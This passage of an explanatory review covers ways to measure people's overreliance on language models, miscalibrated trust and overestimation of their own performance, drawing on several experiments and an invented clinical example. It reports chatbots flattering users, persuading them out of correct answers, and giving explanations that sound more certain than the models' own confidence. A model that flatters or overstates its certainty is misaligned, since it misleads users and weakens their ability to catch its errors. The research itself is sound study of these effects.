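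Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information, uses it perfectly, and can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's. The invented study can illustrate the method's four steps.

1. The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two, which here is the model: 80.
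2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Since there are only two diagnoses, one party is right in every disagreement. Someone who could always tell which would miss only the ten shared mistakes and score 90.
3. The next figure is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the model exactly as often as the real doctors did. They followed it in 30 of 40 disagreements, and the model was right in 30 of 40, so this score is also 90.
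4. The difference between the scores in steps 2 and 3 is the reliance loss, the cost of following too often or too rarely. Here it is zero. The difference between the score in step 3 and the doctors' real score of 78 is the discrimination loss, the cost of following in the wrong cases. Here it is 12 cases.

The framework then divides each loss by the largest possible gain from combining doctor and model, which is 90 − 80 = 10. The discrimination loss becomes 1.2, which means it was larger than the possible gain. The doctors followed the model the right number of times, but in the wrong cases. A general warning to trust the model less would be a poor remedy, because it could lead them to reject good corrections as well as bad ones.

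The result depends heavily on the assumption that a perfect reasoner could always tell who was right. If the cases contained no clues about this, the best policy would be to follow the model every time and score 80, and the doctors, who followed it in only three-quarters of disagreements, would be underrelying. The cases probably contained some clues, but not always enough to tell who was right. Doctors who followed the model in a random three-quarters of disagreements would score 75 on average, and these doctors scored 78, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues account for the uncertainty by calculating high and low estimates of the benchmark.

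They also reanalysed real experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the people, so the experiment could hardly have shown that people and AI do better together.

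Explanations have a poor record of helping people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the paper warns against reading its results as evidence that explanations help people make this distinction. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, though that estimate is very imprecise.

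### Cognitive surrender

The best-known evidence of cognitive surrender, or accepting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny, comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total.

Each participant tried seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and always with a short explanation.

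In the first experiment, some people had no chatbot. The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | Right without the chatbot | Right when its answer was right | Right when its answer was wrong | Wrong answers followed, when people consulted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
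| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The accuracy figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the puzzles in the first experiment. People who used the chatbot frequently did much worse on puzzles where it was wrong. In the second experiment, those who had no time limit and used it at least twice got only 20.4% of these puzzles right.

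Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

The 73.2% figure doesn't show how many people answered wrongly because of the chatbot. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting. More than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong, so many of those who followed it might have made the same mistake unaided. The figure also doesn't measure how hard anyone thought. Somebody who worked through the puzzle and found the chatbot's explanation convincing counts as having surrendered, just like somebody who pasted in the answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is firmer evidence of the chatbot's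 effect because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0% in the first experiment, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

Rewards and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%, though the experiment can't show which of the two caused the increase. Rewards and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without the chatbot. With them, wrong advice left people about 19 percentage points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points without them. Each person tried only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between those gaps may be noise, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm.

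The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In the pooled analysis, time pressure did increase how often people followed wrong answers relative to how often they corrected them, partly because more of those who rejected the chatbot's answer failed to find the right one.

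The objection about rational reliance applies here too, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Assuming half of the chatbot's answers were right, people with access to it in the first experiment got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, slightly more than the 45.8% without it. But these puzzles are easy to check. Anyone who adds a ten-cent ball to a bat costing a dollar more gets $1.20, so people could have spotted the errors, and those who followed them failed to use information they already had.

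### Do people and models do better together?

Researchers measure the net effect of an AI by comparing people who work with it against both people alone and the AI alone. Results from a chatbot that is wrong half the time are a poor guide to the net effect of an ordinary one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made these comparisons in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that the shortfall was mostly in decision tasks. In one of its examples, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

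Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. The results are much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

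The shortfall can reflect either overreliance or underreliance. In the invented study, the doctors scored two cases below the model because they rejected six pieces of good advice and only four pieces of bad advice. When there are two possible answers, people score below a stronger model only if they reject more good advice than bad. They score below their own unaided result only if bad advice misleads them more often than good advice corrects them. An average over hundreds of experiments mixes these two situations.

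A 2024 trial with 50 physicians looks like a case of underreliance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access gained only a small part of that advantage, perhaps because they rejected the model's advice or did not know how to ask for it.

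Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers. This is compatible with the evidence being weak that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even if they get no better at spotting errors. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

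*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture of conversation. It analyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right. The weaker model got only 39% right by itself, but working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

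The same analysis gave a very different result for the Bansal experiments, where the AI gave one piece of advice and people could not reply. People who saw the advice did worse than people who didn't on every question the AI got wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, in conversation, people went from right to wrong on 12.3% of questions with the weaker model and 8.6% with the stronger. People got 55.5% of questions right alone, so they lost more than one in five of those right answers with the weaker model and about one in six with the stronger. These harmful switches are therefore not especially rare, although Riedl and Weidmann call them rare.

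Shaw and Nave also let people converse with the chatbot, and its wrong answers still made them do worse, probably because hidden instructions fixed its answer to each puzzle. An ordinary model may correct a mistake when the user objects or supplies a missing step. Evaluators who plant errors in a conversation should therefore plant only the first wrong statement and let the model respond normally afterwards. Otherwise they will measure how people respond to a model that never corrects itself.

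### Long conversations

Every measure so far needs a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, but these are rarely separate in a long conversation. Requiring the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before she opens the chat restores the separation, but thinking about the case first may itself reduce her overreliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. The simplest is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the text. A large distance between a doctor's draft and her final note suggests that the model influenced her, especially if the new wording resembles the model's. Measures of similarity in meaning can detect this influence even when she has rephrased the model's ideas.

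These are measures of adoption, like the agreement rate, and have the same flaw. Suppose a model drafts a treatment plan and the doctor changes "50 mg" to "5 mg". That correction may have saved the patient's life, but because she deleted only one character, edit distance counts the draft as almost entirely accepted. Scoring each claim separately would be better. The evaluator lists the claims in the model's text, marks the wrong ones, and checks which of those remain in the doctor's note. This takes expert labour and misses anything the model left out. To catch omissions, the evaluator can compare the causes that doctors consider after talking to the model with those that similar doctors list without it.

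A second proposal is to track which of the model's suggestions the person adopts at each turn. If a model suggests a common disease in its second reply and the doctor spends the rest of the conversation refining that idea, a count at the end would record one accepted suggestion and miss its influence on every later turn. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, since a person who adopts many suggestions with little checking may be overrelying on the model even when its output is right.

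Their third proposal is for questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to change jobs. They would judge reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. A person would have overrelied if they relied on the model and didn't achieve the outcome they wanted, and underrelied if they didn't rely on it and missed an outcome that only reliance would have brought.

Outcomes are worth measuring, but defining overreliance and underreliance by them goes too far, because a patient can deteriorate after a correct diagnosis and a person can follow terrible career advice and do well by luck. The definition of underreliance also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes for a single person. Randomly assigning access to the model would show its average effect on outcomes, but not which individuals relied on it too much.

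These measures cover only output that people adopt. The other kind of overreliance is handing over a decision that one should have kept, which can happen even when the model is right. To measure that, a hospital would have to decide in advance which judgements its doctors must make themselves, and then check whether they made them.

### Will better models make the problem go away?

If models keep improving, there will be fewer errors to accept, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will be harder to detect because the output around them will be more convincing. They also argue that people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons.

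This is a good argument for continuing to measure, but it does not show that the harm will grow. Suppose the model in the invented study improved to 98 correct answers out of 100, and the doctors accepted both of its errors. Their relative self-reliance would fall to zero, but they would accept two wrong answers instead of 16. Overriding the model would become the bigger danger, because the doctor would be wrong in almost every disagreement.

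The harm could still grow if people used better models for harder questions, where a single error does more damage and fewer people can recognize it. The harm would also be much harder to measure. If doctors' initial diagnoses were right in half the cases the model got wrong, as they are now, researchers would need 10,000 diagnoses to collect 100 cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, so they would have to plant nearly all the errors they studied. And if the hospital employs its doctors partly to catch the model's mistakes, a relative self-reliance of zero means that they are not doing that part of the job, even if there are only two mistakes to catch.

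## Measuring miscalibrated trust: does the person know when the model is likely to be right?

A doctor who has time to double-check only some of a model's diagnoses has to decide which are most likely to be wrong. Her choice depends on how much she trusts the model in each case.

Trust can be wrong in its overall level or in how it varies from case to case. Suppose that in the invented study each doctor reads the case notes and, before she opens the chat, estimates how likely the model is to get the diagnosis right. The estimates average 92%, but the model is right on 80% of cases, so the doctors' overall trust is 12 points too high. Their estimates also differ little between the cases the model gets right, where they average 93%, and the cases it gets wrong, where they average 88%.

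Correcting the doctors' overall level of trust would not help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If someone told them that the model scores 80%, they might take 12 points off every estimate. They would then put its chance of being right at 81% on the cases it gets right and 76% on the cases it gets wrong, so they would still have little idea which cases to check.

### Comparing expectations with results

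A calibration curve shows where people trust the model too much or too little. The evaluator groups the estimates by size and plots each group's average estimate against the share of cases in that group the model got right. With perfect calibration, the model would be right on 60% of the cases people rated 60%, on 90% of those they rated 90%, and so on.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the invented doctors gave only two estimates, 100% for most cases and 60% when something in the notes made them doubt the model.

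| Doctors' estimate | Cases | Model right | Accuracy | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 100% | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 17.5 points too high |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average size of the error, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.20 × |60 − 70| + 0.80 × |100 − 82.5| = 2 + 14 = 16 points

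This is more than the 12-point gap between the averages, because in the averages the doctors' underestimates on the cases they doubted partly cancel out their overestimates on other cases. ECE ignores the direction of an error, so an evaluator should also report the gap between the averages. In a group of only 20 cases, chance can easily move the accuracy by ten points. Pooling people can also hide errors, since a doctor who always says 100% and a colleague who always says 60% average out at the correct 80%.

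Confidence scores can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. For example, a doctor who is 80% confident in every case and right in 80% of them has an ECE of zero but can't tell which cases to check. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) criticizes ECE as a guide to trust because ECE measures only whether probabilities match outcomes, while the certainty people need before trusting an answer depends on how risky the task is.

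The usual measure of whether someone can tell right answers from wrong ones is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that the doctor gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case the model got right than to a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The invented study has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. In 396 of them, the doctors gave the right answer 100% and the wrong one 60%. In another 1,008, they gave both answers the same estimate. The AUC is (396 + 1,008 / 2) / 1,600 = 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the doctors rechecked the 20 cases they had doubted, they would find six of the model's 20 errors, compared with an average of four if they rechecked 20 cases at random.

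A doctor's estimate of how likely the model is to be right measures different things depending on when the evaluator asks for it. If she has seen only the case notes, her estimate shows whether she knows what kinds of case the model handles well. Once she has read the model's diagnosis, her estimate also depends on whether she agrees with it, so it partly measures her own skill at diagnosis. Both estimates are useful, but an evaluator shouldn't compare one study's early estimates with another's late ones.

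### What people can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with a language model's answer and usually an explanation. After reading each answer, they estimated how likely it was to be right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Users don't normally see this number, but the researchers could calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

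| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people who read its ordinary explanations | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

So the models' internal probabilities contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. With GPT-3.5, it was about 29 points whether or not people thought they knew the subject well.

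The overestimation probably looks worse than it would in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do about as well as usual would therefore have looked overconfident. The AUC is less affected because it depends only on how people rank the answers, though choosing questions by the model's confidence may have inflated the model's own score.

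A second set of experiments varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in the longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all three models, their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

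People also gave higher estimates when an explanation began with confident wording than when it began with uncertain wording. Trusting confident wording is sensible with a careful human adviser, but the models' ordinary explanations sounded more certain than their internal probabilities justified. Wording matched to those probabilities narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make explanations sound too certain, since people prefer long, detailed ones. They also suggest that a model that has already produced an answer may go on to produce whatever text best supports it.

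Conversation may add to the effect. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant argued against a correct answer the person was confident in. It persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation, compared with 17% when they saw only a one-line message giving the same wrong answer.

An AUC of 0.59 is not a good estimate for doctors, because most of the people Steyvers and colleagues tested had no way to check the answers. With GPT-3.5's help, they got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right, about the same as the model alone. When people in the multiple-choice experiments chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

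People who know more seem to be better at telling when the assistant is right. In two other experiments from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the first conversation was about a question the person had already answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed, people adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% of the time if it was false. On questions they had been unsure about, they adopted true answers no more often than false ones.

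A model's own confidence is an imperfect target for a user's trust, because a user who matched it perfectly would inherit its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of model confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In one of the paper's examples, a model that withheld its doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to discard more than half of its right answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

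A human-like manner may also raise trust, though there is less evidence for this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. But people accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time, so seeming human is unlikely to be the main reason they believe a chatbot. Studies of this question need to measure perceived humanness and trust separately. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) does this with one questionnaire on whether the responses seem natural, conscious or lifelike and another on trust.

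### Generalizing from one success

Nobody tests a model on everything they might ask it, so people generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task.

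For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers changed it more often than right ones. A small language model trained on the survey predicted that a person would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some of these generalizations would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

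A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may give it all their mathematics, including the single-variable problems it can't do, while a user of the first model gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right.

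They tested this idea on eight real models, using their predictions of what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, these expectations fitted GPT-4 best. They then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight, to represent a user who needs to be 99% sure before using a model. GPT-4 came last, with a score of 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first, with 0.392. At that weighting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. The two models therefore differ by only about one percentage point of doubt, which is weak evidence that Alpaca would suit such a user better.

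Models' uneven competence is a problem even if that measurement of its effect is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the benefit of using a model depends partly on whether people can find out where it fails. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people guess wrongly about where models fail because models lack some of the abilities behind human performance.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's errors on easy tasks reduce people's use of it more than errors on hard tasks. In the experiment, 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. We might have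 expected them to, since a colleague who failed at something simple would lose our confidence on harder things. The experiment measured use, so it gives only indirect evidence of what people had come to expect from the AI.

### Losing trust after a visible mistake

Trust can also fall too far. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course. They chose in advance whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's (in one study, another person's forecasts replaced their own). The model was more accurate, and human errors in the business student forecasts were 15% to 29% larger than the model's.

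People who had seen the statistical model's forecasts next to the true results were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Most people who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts had seen the model do better. Even they tended to choose it less, though in one study that difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. Seeing human forecasters make larger mistakes did not reliably lower confidence in them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion.

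This seems inconsistent with people believing a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Everyone who watched the statistical model also saw the true results, whereas people who ask a chatbot for advice may never learn whether it was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested the effect of feedback. People discussed four questions with an assistant that researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In a fifth conversation, both versions of the assistant argued against a correct answer that the person was confident about. Among people who had learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right persuaded 67% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that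 could be due to chance.

Feedback therefore taught people how good the assistant was overall, but not how to spot individual errors. Two-thirds of those who had learned to trust the reliable assistant gave up a correct answer the first time the assistant was wrong. Their trust was reasonable given the evidence they had, but it still led them to accept an answer they should have doubted.

Suspicion seems to help when the model is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong, and those with more digital literacy were more accurate.

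### What questionnaires and surveys can show

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. The Human-Computer Trust scale, for example, covers how understandable, competent and reliable a system seems, along with personal attachment to it and faith in it. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a newer scale for language models. In its first version, people rated eight statements from 1 to 5. Four were about feelings and four were about more reasoned trust.

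These scales can show whether one group trusts a model more than another, but they cannot show whether either group's trust matches the model's accuracy, because a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. A total score can also rise because people have grown fond of the chatbot, even if they expect no more of it than before. To detect miscalibration, the evaluator has to ask for a prediction that can be checked, such as how many of the next 100 diagnoses the model will get right.

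People's ratings can also differ from their behavior. In one of the experiments without feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 3.0 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had always been wrong. They had noticed some difference, but the two assistants were about equally persuasive in the final conversation, at 90% and 89%.

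General trust and trust on a particular task can also relate differently to behaviour. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described about three real tasks, giving 936 usable examples. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI, in themselves and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also reported whether they had thought critically, and said they had in 59% of the examples.

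People who were one point more confident in the AI, on a five-point scale, had roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. People who were more confident in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the output, were more likely to report it. Trust in generative AI as a whole, measured by a separate questionnaire, had no detectable link with whether people reported critical thinking. A hospital that used only a general questionnaire could therefore miss people's confidence about the task at hand, which is the kind linked to critical thinking.

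The survey cannot show that trusting AI makes people think less, and Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causes. An easy task could produce both high confidence and little scrutiny. Scrutiny could also lower confidence by exposing mistakes. To find out, an experimenter could tell a random half of a group the model's true error rate and count how often each half checks the model's answers.

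The study also can't show whether anyone's trust was miscalibrated, because nobody measured how well the AI did the tasks. A worker who lets ChatGPT correct her spelling without checking it may have judged its reliability correctly. The measure of critical thinking is also shaky because it relies on self-reports, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

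More recent surveys have the same weakness. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate information from AI chatbots in the previous 30 days. That shows most users know chatbots make mistakes, but people can report only the mistakes they noticed, so a low figure could mean either that the chatbot was accurate or that users missed its mistakes.

### Why a new model needs a new measurement

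Calibration depends on both the person and the model, so it can change when the model is replaced, even if the person's expectations stay the same. Suppose the hospital in the invented study switched to a model that was right on 98 cases out of 100. Doctors who still expected 92% had overestimated the old model by 12 points and would now underestimate the new one by six. Discrimination could change too, because the new model might fail on different kinds of case. A doctor who had learned to be wary of the old model on one rare disease might keep checking those cases even though the new model's errors were in others.

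Published figures go out of date for the same reason. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were far weaker than the models of late 2026, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-4.5, which *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used in its first experiment. How much people overestimated those models is weak evidence of how they judge current ones. The effect of long explanations is more likely to last, since it concerns how people read. But readers change as well, and Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting data like theirs repeatedly because people may generalize differently as they come to understand the models better.

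A hospital can prepare for model updates by keeping a set of cases with known diagnoses and running each new version on them. Comparing the results with the doctors' existing estimates, made from the case notes, of how likely the model is to be right shows how far off their trust will be if nobody tells them about the change. Estimates that doctors made after reading the old model's explanations can't be used for this, because the new explanations may be longer or sound more certain. The set also has to grow as models improve, because better models make fewer errors and an AUC based on only two errors would be very unreliable.

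## Measuring metacognitive blindness: does the person know how well they are doing?

A doctor could know exactly how often the model is right and still misjudge her own work with it. She might think she catches more of its mistakes than she does, take credit for diagnoses that came from the model, or assume she would do nearly as well alone. These are all forms of metacognitive blindness, and they can lead her to use the model when she shouldn't or to stop checking it.

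### How people judge their own thinking

People judge how well they are thinking partly by cues such as effort and fluency, meaning how easily they read, recall or work something out. An answer that comes easily feels more likely to be right than one that takes a long struggle. A language model interferes with both cues because it does the work, leaving the user no struggle to notice, and writes fluently whether or not the answer is right.

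In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) compare the user to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks, decide what to delegate and judge the results. A user faces the same demands when she decides whether to use the model at all, writes a prompt and evaluates the answer. If the answer is poor, she has to work out whether she asked badly, the model is weak at this kind of task, or she was unlucky.

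Most of the evidence that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite on misleading cues predates chatbots. People are more likely to judge an answer correct if it appears sooner after the question. They are more confident of remembering something they found online if the search was fast, although the speed has no apparent effect on their memory. Searching online can also inflate people's confidence in their own knowledge. Tankelevitch and colleagues reasoned that a model's long, instant answers might likewise raise users' confidence in their ability to evaluate those answers. This was still a hypothesis in 2024, when they noted a lack of studies that measure and manipulate users' self-confidence with generative AI.

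Later experiments give it some support. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half of its answers were wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone.

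Misjudging one's own ability can cause both overreliance and underreliance. People who doubt their abilities offload more work than equally able people who don't. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

### Bias and sensitivity

Metacognitive bias is the person's estimate of their score minus their actual score. In the invented study, the doctors guess they got 88 of the 100 cases right with the model, but they got 78 right, so their bias is +10. The evaluator can calculate a bias for the other two kinds of blindness in the same way.

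| What the doctors estimate | Estimate | True figure | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases they got right with the model | 88 | 78 | +10 |
| Cases they could have got right alone | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| Right final diagnoses they had reached before the model's advice | 66 | 54 | +12 |

The true figures for the last two rows come from the diagnoses that doctors recorded before they opened the chat. The doctors were right on 60 cases at that point but later gave up six of those diagnoses, which leaves 54 correct final diagnoses that were their own. The other 24 came from the model.

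The bias of +10 may come mostly from the doctors overestimating the model rather than their own ability. They expected it to be right on 92% of cases and agreed with it on 90 of the 100. A doctor who did both could easily guess 88 even if she judged her own ability accurately. To test this, the evaluator can tell a random half of the doctors that the model scores 80, then ask everyone to estimate their own score. If the informed half guess close to 78, most of the error came from overestimating the model.

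Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as it is for trust, but here the doctor rates her confidence in her own final answer instead of the model's. Suppose she gives eight answers and rates her confidence in each.

- Her confidence in the five right answers is 90, 85, 80, 70 and 60.
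- Her confidence in the three wrong answers is 88, 75 and 65.

Pairing every right answer with every wrong one makes 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. The 90 is higher than all three wrong answers, the 85 and the 80 are each higher than two, the 70 is higher than one and the 60 is higher than none. That makes eight pairs in the correct order, so the AUC is 8/15 = 0.53, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. A real study would need many more answers.

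As with trust, correcting the overall level would not improve sensitivity. If the doctor subtracted ten points from every rating, her AUC would still be 0.53.

The AUC has an advantage over a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy, which a person's general habits of responding can distort (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*). But *The future of metacognition research* points out that the AUC still depends on how well people do the task, so it can differ between two groups just because one finds the task easier.

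Researchers often deal with this by using a measure called meta-d′. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as a common disease and a rare one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency, which shows how good their self-monitoring is for their level of performance.

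Some papers use the word "bias" differently. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* defines metacognitive bias as a person's average confidence, without subtracting their score. By that definition, someone who is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a high bias.

### Law school problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how well people judge their own performance when using a language model. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in its 2026 volume as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

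Participants solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each problem. They had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they guessed how many they had got right.

Study 1 had 246 participants, all of whom used the model. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, averaging 9.45. Study 2 had 452 participants and its own group without AI. The researchers also promised a bonus in Study 2 for accurate self-assessments, in case people in Study 1 had not tried to judge themselves well.

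| | Score out of 20 | Guessed score | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with the model | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, with the model | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |

People scored more than three points higher with the model's help, but on average they still did slightly worse than the model alone (13.65). They overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

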